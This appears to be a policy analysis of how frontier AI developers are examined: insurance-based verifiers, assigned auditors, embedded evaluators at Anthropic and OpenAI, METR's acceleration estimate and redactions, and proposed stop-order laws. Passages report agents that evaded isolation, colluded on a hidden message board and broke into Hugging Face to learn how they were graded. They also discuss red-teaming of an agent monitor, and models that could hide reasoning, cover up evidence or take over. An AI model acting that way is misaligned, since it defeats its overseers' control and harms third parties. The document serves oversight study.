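Supporters of private verifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories, a private company that manufacturers pay to test their products and whose safety mark appears on billions of them. Weil answers that the laboratory earned its reputation while working for fire insurers, who backed it when it began in 1894 because they paid when faulty wiring burned down a building. Manufacturers can pay for the tests today without biasing them because a product's buyers are usually the people it might hurt, so they want a mark they can trust. But an AI model might attack a company that has never used it. The developer's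 customers have less reason to care about that risk, so their demand for safety is too weak to keep a verifier honest.

Car insurance is closer to what Weil has in mind. Almost every American state requires drivers to insure against harm to other people. Insurers pay for that harm, so they fund an institute that rates, among other things, how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

Under Weil's plan, the law would require a frontier developer to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance. Before selling a policy, the insurer would examine the company with its own experts or hire an outside evaluator. It would base the premium on safety test results, the computing power used in training and how the company deploys its models. It could refuse to continue cover until the company fixed a problem, and would charge more if a model was hard to evaluate. Policies would last a year, with a new examination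 if the developer began a major training run, released a model's weights or found unexpected abilities.

The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay. Weil thinks neither task requires special knowledge of AI. A developer could still shop around, but an insurer that competed by being careless would eventually lose money.

Weil argues that insurers can price a risk with no history, though sceptics disagree. As Weil points out, insurers covered satellite launches before there were any records of losses, and a 1957 law created insurance pools for nuclear reactors when none had melted down. An insurer doesn't need to know the exact probability of a disaster, only a price at which it is willing to take the risk. This argument seems right for harms like data breaches, where insurers already have some experience with related policies.

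Weil concedes that insurance won't price the worst catastrophes. No insurer could pay for damage on the scale of COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Once the damage exceeds what an insurer can pay, further damage costs the insurer nothing.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a $10 billion insurance policy. In any year, there is a 1 percent chance that its models cause $2 billion in damage and a 1 in 10,000 chance that they cause $1 trillion.

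| Possible event | Expected damage per year | Expected insurance payout per year |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion loss | $20 million | $20 million |
| $1 trillion catastrophe | $100 million | $1 million |
| Total | $120 million | $21 million |

The catastrophe accounts for 83 percent of the expected damage but less than 5 percent of the expected payout. A safeguard that halved the risk of catastrophe would save society $50 million a year on average, but would save the insurer only half a million. If the safeguard cost the developer $5 million a year, the reduction in its premium would fall far short of that cost.

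Weil therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, with public oversight of the extreme risks. Developers could also share the cost of a catastrophe caused by any one of them, as American nuclear operators do after an accident. This would give developers a reason to watch each other. For losses beyond that, Congress could share the cost, as it does for terrorism. Weil also argues that the precautions that prevent smaller losses, such as better containment and protection against model theft, will often prevent larger ones. This is plausible for hacking by AI agents, but much less so for AI help with biological weapons, where the first loss may already be a large one.

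Another problem is that liability insurance pays only when the law makes the developer responsible. If a criminal used a model to plan an attack and courts blamed only the criminal, the insurer would owe nothing, so it would have little reason to investigate that danger beforehand. Setting the minimum cover also requires more knowledge of AI than Weil suggests, because somebody has to estimate how much damage a model could do.

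Weil thinks Congress could add insurance to the FRONTIER Act with an amendment. It would also have to rewrite the immunity clause. Otherwise an insurer that served as a licensed verifier might argue after a catastrophe that the law excused it from paying.

### Examiners from a public body

The Federation of American Scientists would keep private auditors but take away the developer's power to choose them. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. The Federation prefers private specialists under government supervision to a federal agency that does the audits itself, because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to use their expertise.

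This design is the closest to the Gujarat reform, in which auditors became much more honest after the researchers assigned them at random and paid them from a central fund. But developers would opt in to the fee, whereas every plant in the Gujarat trial already had to submit an audit. A developer that expected a bad report could stay out, and the companies that joined would probably be those with the least to hide. Congress could fix this by making the fee compulsory, or governments could refuse to buy models from companies that didn't pay it.

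The clearinghouse would also attract attempts to influence it. Developers that couldn't choose their own auditor could still lobby over which firms it accredited. Assigning accredited auditors at random would make this harder, especially if the clearinghouse published its reasons for accepting or rejecting each firm.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) goes further and would have the government itself examine each covered developer. Officials would test models, inspect safety practices, and decide whether a company followed its own framework and whether that framework was adequate. Accredited private verifiers might help later, but only the government could impose binding consequences. The advocacy group also wants regular confidential reports to the government on how far developers are automating AI research, which audits of released models would largely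 miss.

A government agency that examines developers directly doesn't depend on them for fees, and a law could give it a right of access. Britain's institute shows that a government can hire people able to do much of the work. The American center would need more staff and a permanent leader, though by the earlier rough estimate the audits themselves would cost less than its current budget. But direct examination gives a lot of power to officials who may have political reasons to favour or punish a company.

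### Which design answers which objection

Having a neutral body assign examiners best addresses the worry that they will try to please the companies that hire them. Insurance is the next best option for ordinary losses because leniency costs the insurer money. Licensing alone is weaker, as Gujarat's old rules showed, and Illinois has no licensing at all.

Lawmakers could attach a good access rule to any of the four designs. The FRONTIER Act's rule for verifiers is the strongest among the American laws and bills described here, because it covers staff, running systems and internal models. An insurer could negotiate similar access, but another insurer might win the business by asking for less. A clearinghouse that assigned excellent auditors would achieve little if companies could refuse them access.

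The standards body has the best access to the developers' knowledge needed to keep tests up to date. Private verifiers have the clearest duty to update them, since under the FRONTIER Act a verifier would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. But verifiers may keep a good test secret because it helps them win clients, while a standards body could share it with everyone. The government could get some of the benefits of both designs by having the standards body develop tests and letting independent examiners decide how to use them.

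Rare catastrophes are the hardest case because a verifier could be lenient for years without anyone noticing, and an insurer would pay for only a small part of the damage. This is the strongest argument for having a public agency do some of the examinations, or at least regularly repeat private examiners' work. Unlike a private examiner, the agency wouldn't risk losing a client by looking for dangers, though it might still miss them.

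Private examiners would be less exposed to political interference, provided that officials can't replace them for reaching an inconvenient conclusion. A clearinghouse would be somewhere in between, because politicians could influence who ran it but would find it harder to dictate an audit's result if they didn't know in advance who would conduct the audit.

Lawmakers could combine these designs. With a fairly small change to the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would assign each verifier for a fixed term of two or three years and collect its fee from the developer. The developer could object to a verifier over a conflict of interest, but couldn't dismiss one for a harsh report. A second team would repeat part of one assessment each year, and insurance could cover the smaller losses. The main difficulty would be finding enough verifiers to make the assignments meaningful.

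Even that combination would leave open how much risk is acceptable. The FRONTIER Act's standard, that benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk, could allow a very dangerous model if it was also very useful. An insurer's limit would depend on what it could afford to pay, and a standards body's on what its members could achieve. An honest examiner with full access can estimate the risk, but someone else has to decide whether the public should bear it.

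## What examiners inside the companies have found

Illinois won't require audits until January 2028, and Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, so outside examiners worked inside frontier developers in 2026 by invitation. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise on 12 September. By early December METR had published a long assessment from inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had agreed terms with four organisations whose work had barely started.

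### The comparison with bank examiners

An embedded evaluator works in the developer's offices for weeks or months, reads internal records and questions the staff. Until recently, most outside evaluators received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model can do damage during internal deployment, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to warnings. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo wants to do this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the first two points are hard to dispute.

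Amodei cited banking as a precedent. Examiners stationed inside the largest American banks learn how a bank runs in practice, so they know which records to ask for and can tell when a manager's answer is odd. An evaluator who spends months at an AI company should gain the same advantage.

METR has none of a bank examiner's legal powers. Federal law lets bank examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank can't choose them or send them away, and their agency can fine the bank or order it to stop an unsafe practice. METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic lets it, and if it finds something dangerous, it can only tell the company and publish.

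METR has a right to publish that bank examiners lack. Their reports to regulators are confidential, so the public seldom learns what they found. Both kinds of examiner may come to share the staff's view of the dangers after months in the same office, which is the cultural capture that Kwak described.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members use the company's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company can, however, require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information.

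Anthropic withholds some information from the public because it could help people misuse its models. It withholds other information, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. The company wants evaluators to see this material and publish "reasoned conclusions" about it. Among other things, it expects evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

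METR meets the financial part of that test because it takes no money from AI companies. Operational independence is harder for anyone who works in Anthropic's offices, on its laptops and with its permission.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, whose policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would be especially useful because outsiders can't go into the company to check METR's work.

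### How fast Anthropic is improving

On 5 November METR published its first long study from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research there. If models help to build their successors, a company may develop a dangerous AI ability sooner than anyone outside expects, and governments will have less time to respond.

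METR's staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, along with employee surveys. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free model use, mostly for analysing the data.

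Some of the data covered models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that it was useful for METR to learn when each model became available to most employees. An outsider who knows only release dates can't tell how long a model has been helping with research inside the company, and may never hear of one that stays internal. But METR worked only from records and interviews. It did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer them.

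The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR's central estimate was that this number rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. At the new pace, a year brings as much progress as about 23 months did at the old one.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period | Months of earlier progress in one year |
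|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 | 23 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 | 17 |
| Range that would not surprise METR | 1.3 to 3 | 16 to 36 |

The figure of 1.4 has two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later speed-up. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals', in which case the wider comparison would tend to understate its progress. The second explanation makes Anthropic look better at building useful models, but it is more worrying because the higher estimate would then be closer to the truth.

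METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but called this substantially uncertain. On one simple reading, if Anthropic now moves twice as fast as before, AI contributes 80 percentage points of the 100 percent increase, and without AI the company would move about 20 percent faster than before. If the true increase is only 30 percent, AI contributes 24 points. METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought other factors had probably played a part in late 2025.

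The assessment found that models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of AI training on their own, although researchers at the company described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

All these figures concern well-specified tasks with answers that a computer can easily mark. Nobody knows how closely progress on them tracks progress on messier work. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning that models score so highly that there is little room left to show improvement. AP (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a fair summary of the main finding but a stronger claim than METR made.

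The estimate is still much better than what the public had before, because no outsider could have measured the progress of unreleased models from release announcements. The range is wide, from 1.1 to 2.9, but every method METR tried gave a figure above 1, which indicates some acceleration.

### What Anthropic removed

Readers can't check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and say whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

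METR used that right in full, publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the items METR could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of how much Anthropic's algorithms had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. It acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

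Anthropic said that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is believable, since a rival that learned which research methods were working could copy them, and someone who worries about a race in AI should not want that. But nearly any number about training could help a rival a little, including one that embarrasses Anthropic, and readers can't tell which kind was removed.

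The missing evidence also mattered more than it would in an ordinary measurement. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Another qualified team might have reached a different answer from the same records. Giving a second team access would test this without requiring Anthropic to publish anything.

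This assessment began two months before Anthropic announced its October terms, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. The October terms are supposed to limit redactions to set categories. But Anthropic counts compute and training information as commercially sensitive, and much of what it removed in November seems to be of that kind, so the narrower terms might have made little difference to this report.

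Developers had also controlled what examiners could publish in an earlier review. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company approved which non-public facts could appear in the public version.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Redaction terms don't cover this kind of limit. The figure would have been a good test of Amodei's promise, made in the same essay as his pledge on evaluators, to redouble the company's safety work. Commercial sensitivity is a weak reason for stopping the check, since Anthropic could have redacted the number afterwards.

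### Where METR and Anthropic disagreed

Anthropic published its second Risk Report in August 2026. It ran to 186 pages and covered February to July. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) said the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low" but was noticeably less confident, because models had saturated its best tests.

Brinsa compared the public report with passages from a private version that METR saw. The public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would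 have been more informative than "less than two".

Both phrases accurately describe 1.97. But the uncertainty in these estimates is many times larger than 0.03, so nobody could say with any confidence whether the true value was above or below two. The private evidence therefore did not support the boundary that the public wording implied.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the larger assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. It disagreed about the early warning threshold, which Anthropic set to signal that automated research was becoming a serious concern. METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed this threshold. These judgments are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come while the risk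 is still low.

In an earlier review of the same part of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its employees used models. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk because of its small sample, wording and coarse questions, and cited its own research showing that people answer such surveys inaccurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. In its later review, METR had internal data and could make its own estimate as well as criticise the argument. This is probably the best evidence so far that deeper access improves an examination.

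The review came late, however, appearing 16 weeks after the date of the models it discussed. At 1.9 times its earlier pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it had previously made in about seven months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help govern the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so. An examiner already working inside the company could start reviewing the next report while the company was still writing it.

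### OpenAI's terms

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with a separate subject: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it will work from |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring records, talks with researchers |
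| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions of the model saved during training, transcripts, monitoring records |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The models' internal calculations |

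Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, but it can also reward cheating. METR may choose its own priorities and experiments within the selected run, but it can't choose a different run. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to have METR test its monitoring again.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims the team will check: that training did not give models a reason to subvert their developers, that hard tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because if a model could hide its reasoning, a clean record of internal use would be weak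 evidence that it had not tried.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends checking claims one by one. This makes an inspection much more definite, because the company has to state what it believes before the examiners look. Apollo also warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

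Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the conditions. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. OpenAI pays for computing power but not for the work, and it approves the staff that Transluce sends. Transluce can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI refuses. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion about the programme as a whole and thinks it falls short of Altman's September promise, although he is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

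OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information and delays in publication. It also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that exist only inside the company, and Transluce will test at least one of these. This restriction is serious because outsiders can study released models without inside access. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the company's overseers should still learn about the internal models.

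Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer says a monitoring system was off for a week, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and the logs are unclear, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company control over some of the evidence that is hardest to get any other way.

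Goodfire's role looks less like an audit, since the main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares its work to contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Its work may well make models safer, but a company that needs independent scrutiny would do better to rely on the other three.

In an earlier, smaller exercise, one employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. In October they reported finding several new vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, their findings concerned the system as it stood on and before 21 July, and OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities that affected live use, though METR had not verified the fixes. METR's March pilot at Anthropic also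 took three weeks and found faults, so two developers have now learned about real weaknesses from one or two visitors. Such visits are good at finding problems but can't show that none remain.

### Investigating the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The investigation that followed tested outsiders in a different role, explaining harm after it had happened. METR published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

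METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from each other, had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

Hundreds of agents sharing information and joining the same attack is a much bigger problem than a single faulty agent, because it suggests that training produced the same tendency in all of them. The finding about motive also affects the remedy, since a company can protect an answer key fairly easily, but agents that try to find out how they are being graded might misbehave in any graded task. Earlier joint research by Apollo and OpenAI fits this reading. It found that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what users ask for.

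Investigators have to infer an agent's motive from what it did and wrote, and its written reasoning may not show why it acted as it did. They also rely on complete records. In October METR warned that AI systems could start covering up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

Investigating an incident is easier in some ways than assessing a company in advance. Investigators know what happened and roughly when, so they can ask for particular logs, and the victim has records that the developer doesn't control. On 28 July, before its own findings appeared, METR published a list of the questions and access that such an investigation would need. The main drawback is that someone has already been harmed.

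Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. This is a good argument for putting examiners inside the company during training, but it doesn't prove that they would have noticed the problem. OpenAI's own employees had far more access than any outside examiner, and they didn't prevent the break-in.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

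An examiner inside a company learns a lot from its employees if they are willing to talk. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

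Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. The two accounts may not conflict on every point. An employee could break a genuine confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needed to know, and a company could enforce that rule more strictly because it disliked what the evaluator might learn.

The October dismissals may make OpenAI's employees more careful with outside examiners. An engineer who isn't sure which conversations are allowed is safest saying nothing. OpenAI's November arrangements include a protocol for discussions with employees, which could help by clarifying what they may say. But an employee who remembers the dismissals will probably want a written promise that they won't be fired for answering an assessor honestly. Mowshowitz reports that some former OpenAI safety researchers considered the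 November conditions unacceptable.

### Is METR a meaningful check?

Four days after Altman's promise, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Amodei's suggestion that METR is a meaningful check looked to Gyges like an attempt to evade oversight.

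Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw. Gyges thinks that by this standard METR might have to stop examining Anthropic altogether.

In another example, from the November assessment, one member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this conflict and had a colleague who didn't share it review that person's work. Most audit firms would have taken the person off the case. METR may have felt it couldn't spare anyone from a team of two and a half full-time equivalents.

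METR's published work doesn't look especially lenient, though close ties to a company should make an examiner lenient. In May, METR called Anthropic's argument inadequate. In November, it said that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold, criticised the company's wording and complained about missing evidence. It did agree that the risk was low, which a sceptic could take as a sign of bias, and nobody outside can rule that out because most of the evidence is secret. But METR didn't accept "less than two", which would have been an easy way to please Anthropic.

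Gyges has a stronger case on staffing. METR spent about 27 person-weeks on a single question about one company, and large uncertainties remained. Having six people inside Anthropic is an improvement, but METR has also promised OpenAI two assessments and still tests models before release. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so the shortage is of qualified people rather than money. METR also had two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Any organisation that holds several developers' secrets will have to spend some staff time protecting them.

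The evidence since September almost completely supports Gyges's argument about authority. Anthropic could decline individual requests, it cancelled the check on computing power, and it removed most of the key evidence from the public report. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which a bank examiner doesn't have to worry about. Even so, METR published the criticism, and Anthropic could not stop it from revealing that the evidence was missing.

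## Who acts on a bad finding, and independence from government

In November, METR reported that Anthropic might have crossed its own warning threshold for automated research. METR could publish that judgment but couldn't make the company respond. A finding changes what a developer does only if customers, courts or officials act on it. Governments can act most forcefully, but a government with the power to stop dangerous models can also use safety as a pretext for other goals.

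### From publication to a stop order

Publishing a bad finding is the mildest consequence and needs no new law. It may put off customers and investors or persuade legislators to act. But few readers can judge a technical finding, and a company can wait until readers lose interest. The Belfer Center found no specific public response to 86 percent of the significant risks it collected. When a company does change course, the reason can be unclear. METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Less than four weeks later, the company promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). METR's report may have contributed, but Dario Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since September.

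Losing a certificate hurts a developer more if something valuable depends on it, as it would if a government bought models only from certified developers. But an examiner may hesitate to withdraw a certificate from a large company, because the penalty is all or nothing. The FRONTIER Act requires very large developers to have a licensed verifier but doesn't require a favourable report before a release, so they have no certificate to lose.

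A report that finds a danger in a model can hurt its developer in court years later. If the developer ignores the warning and the model injures someone, the injured person can use the report to argue that the developer failed to take reasonable care. This gives the developer a reason to fix the problem even if no regulator reads the report. But people can sue only after someone has been harmed, and they must prove what caused the harm. No company could pay for the largest catastrophes. Amodei wants to keep liability alongside regulation, and says that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but thinks it isn't enough on its own.

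A company can be fined before anyone is injured, but a fine deters it only if the amount exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a new model brings in an extra $20 million a day. The FRONTIER Act's usual maximum of $1 million a day for each violation would take 5 percent of that, or $365 million over a year. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of worldwide revenue would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

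An order to delay or stop a release or a training run can prevent the harm altogether if it comes in time, but it can't recall weights that a company has already published. It also does the most damage when the finding behind it is wrong, because users lose a useful product and the developer falls behind its rivals.

### What the FRONTIER Act would punish

The FRONTIER Act, which is before the U.S. House of Representatives, would fine a very large developer that failed to hire a verifier, refused it access, missed a reporting deadline or misled the government about its response. But it would not fine a developer for ignoring the verifier's advice. If the verifier judges the developer's response inadequate, the government finds out, but the developer has not broken any rule. The licensing regulations might add a duty to fix problems, since the bill requires them to cover "circumstances mandating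 corrective action", though that phrase could refer to the verifiers instead.

A developer could also owe fines for breaking its own published safety framework. The risk of fines gives it a reason to promise little, although the government would set minimum requirements for the framework's contents.

The bill provides a stop order for the worst findings. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The scope of this power depends heavily on the word "imminent". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in certain kinds of incident. An imminent one is "a present or impending catastrophic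 risk". Read literally, this requires only that the risk exist now, even if the disaster is years away. On that reading, the Secretary could stop almost any model with poor safeguards against biological attack. If courts decided instead that the disaster itself must be close, the government could do little about a developer whose safeguards were poor but whose models posed no immediate threat.

The Secretary can start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without warning the company if the danger is too urgent. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, at which it can see the information behind the order and the Secretary must show adequate evidence for it. The Secretary, who issued the order, also decides the result. A final order needs written reasons and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. Defying an order could cost the company $10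 million a day, only half of what the hypothetical model earns, but anyone who willfully defied one could also go to prison for up to ten years.

No court could review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it, except on constitutional claims. The company in the example could therefore lose 45 days of extra income, or $900 million, before a judge saw the evidence. The court could then overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

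Some in the industry think this kind of law goes too far. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in the draft that preceded the bill. Two of that draft's main sections would have expired after three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a feature Collingridge would have liked. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, so a mistake in it would be harder to undo.

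### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's own draft, which Politico reported on 16 October, sets almost the same threshold of harm but requires a court decision before the government can block a model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) says a judge in Washington would decide whether to halt the model.

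In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. That is plausible, since officials cut off Fable 5 in June without asking a judge. Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies". But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company also said it would rewrite the section overriding some state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough".

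Whether the court should come first depends on how often officials are right. Suppose officials believe that a model could cause a $100 billion disaster, and a court needs ten days to decide. If the danger is real, there is a 5 percent chance that the disaster happens during those ten days, so waiting for the court has an expected cost of $5 billion. If the danger isn't real, a 45-day provisional order wastes $900 million. With p as the probability that the officials are right, the two costs are equal when

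5p = 0.9(1 − p), or p ≈ 0.15.

Above that, it is better to let officials act first. For a $1 billion disaster, the bills' damage threshold, the expected cost of waiting falls to $50 million, and officials would have to be about 95 percent sure. The calculation assumes that courts always reach the right answer and that officials act in good faith. The best argument for Anthropic's approach is that an official who wanted to punish a company could issue an order without really believing in the danger.

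### Amodei's plan to slow down

Six weeks after the draft leaked, Amodei proposed something stronger. He had explained in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), why he wanted to slow AI development. He wrote that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that a more capable version of the group of agents that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment.

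*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how quickly AI can improve itself, and slow the whole industry. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that government should be able to block releases and internal training that pose "an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

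| Proposal | What the government could stop | How serious the risk must be | Who decides first |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Development, release or internal use | Present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's October draft | Release or use | Foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale | A judge |
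| Amodei's November outline | Release, internal training or internal use | "Unacceptable risk to the public" | The government, through a defined process |

Amodei's test would let officials act before a disaster was close, but it would also give them more room to act for bad reasons. He and the House bill's sponsors also disagree about state laws. In a statement from the Office of Representative Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters praised the FRONTIER Act for setting uniform standards in place of differing state ones. Amodei now wants federal law to be mostly a minimum that states can exceed. State laws would then provide a backup if the federal government failed to enforce its own.

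His most specific proposal is that a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help improve later ones. A government agency could extend the wait. In the meantime, the company could still sell the new model and use older ones for research. Enforcing this would require someone inside the company, because outsiders can't see which model its researchers use. The examiner would also have to decide whether a new model was "significantly" more capable, and METR and Anthropic have already disagreed over whether "less than two" was a fair description of 1.97.

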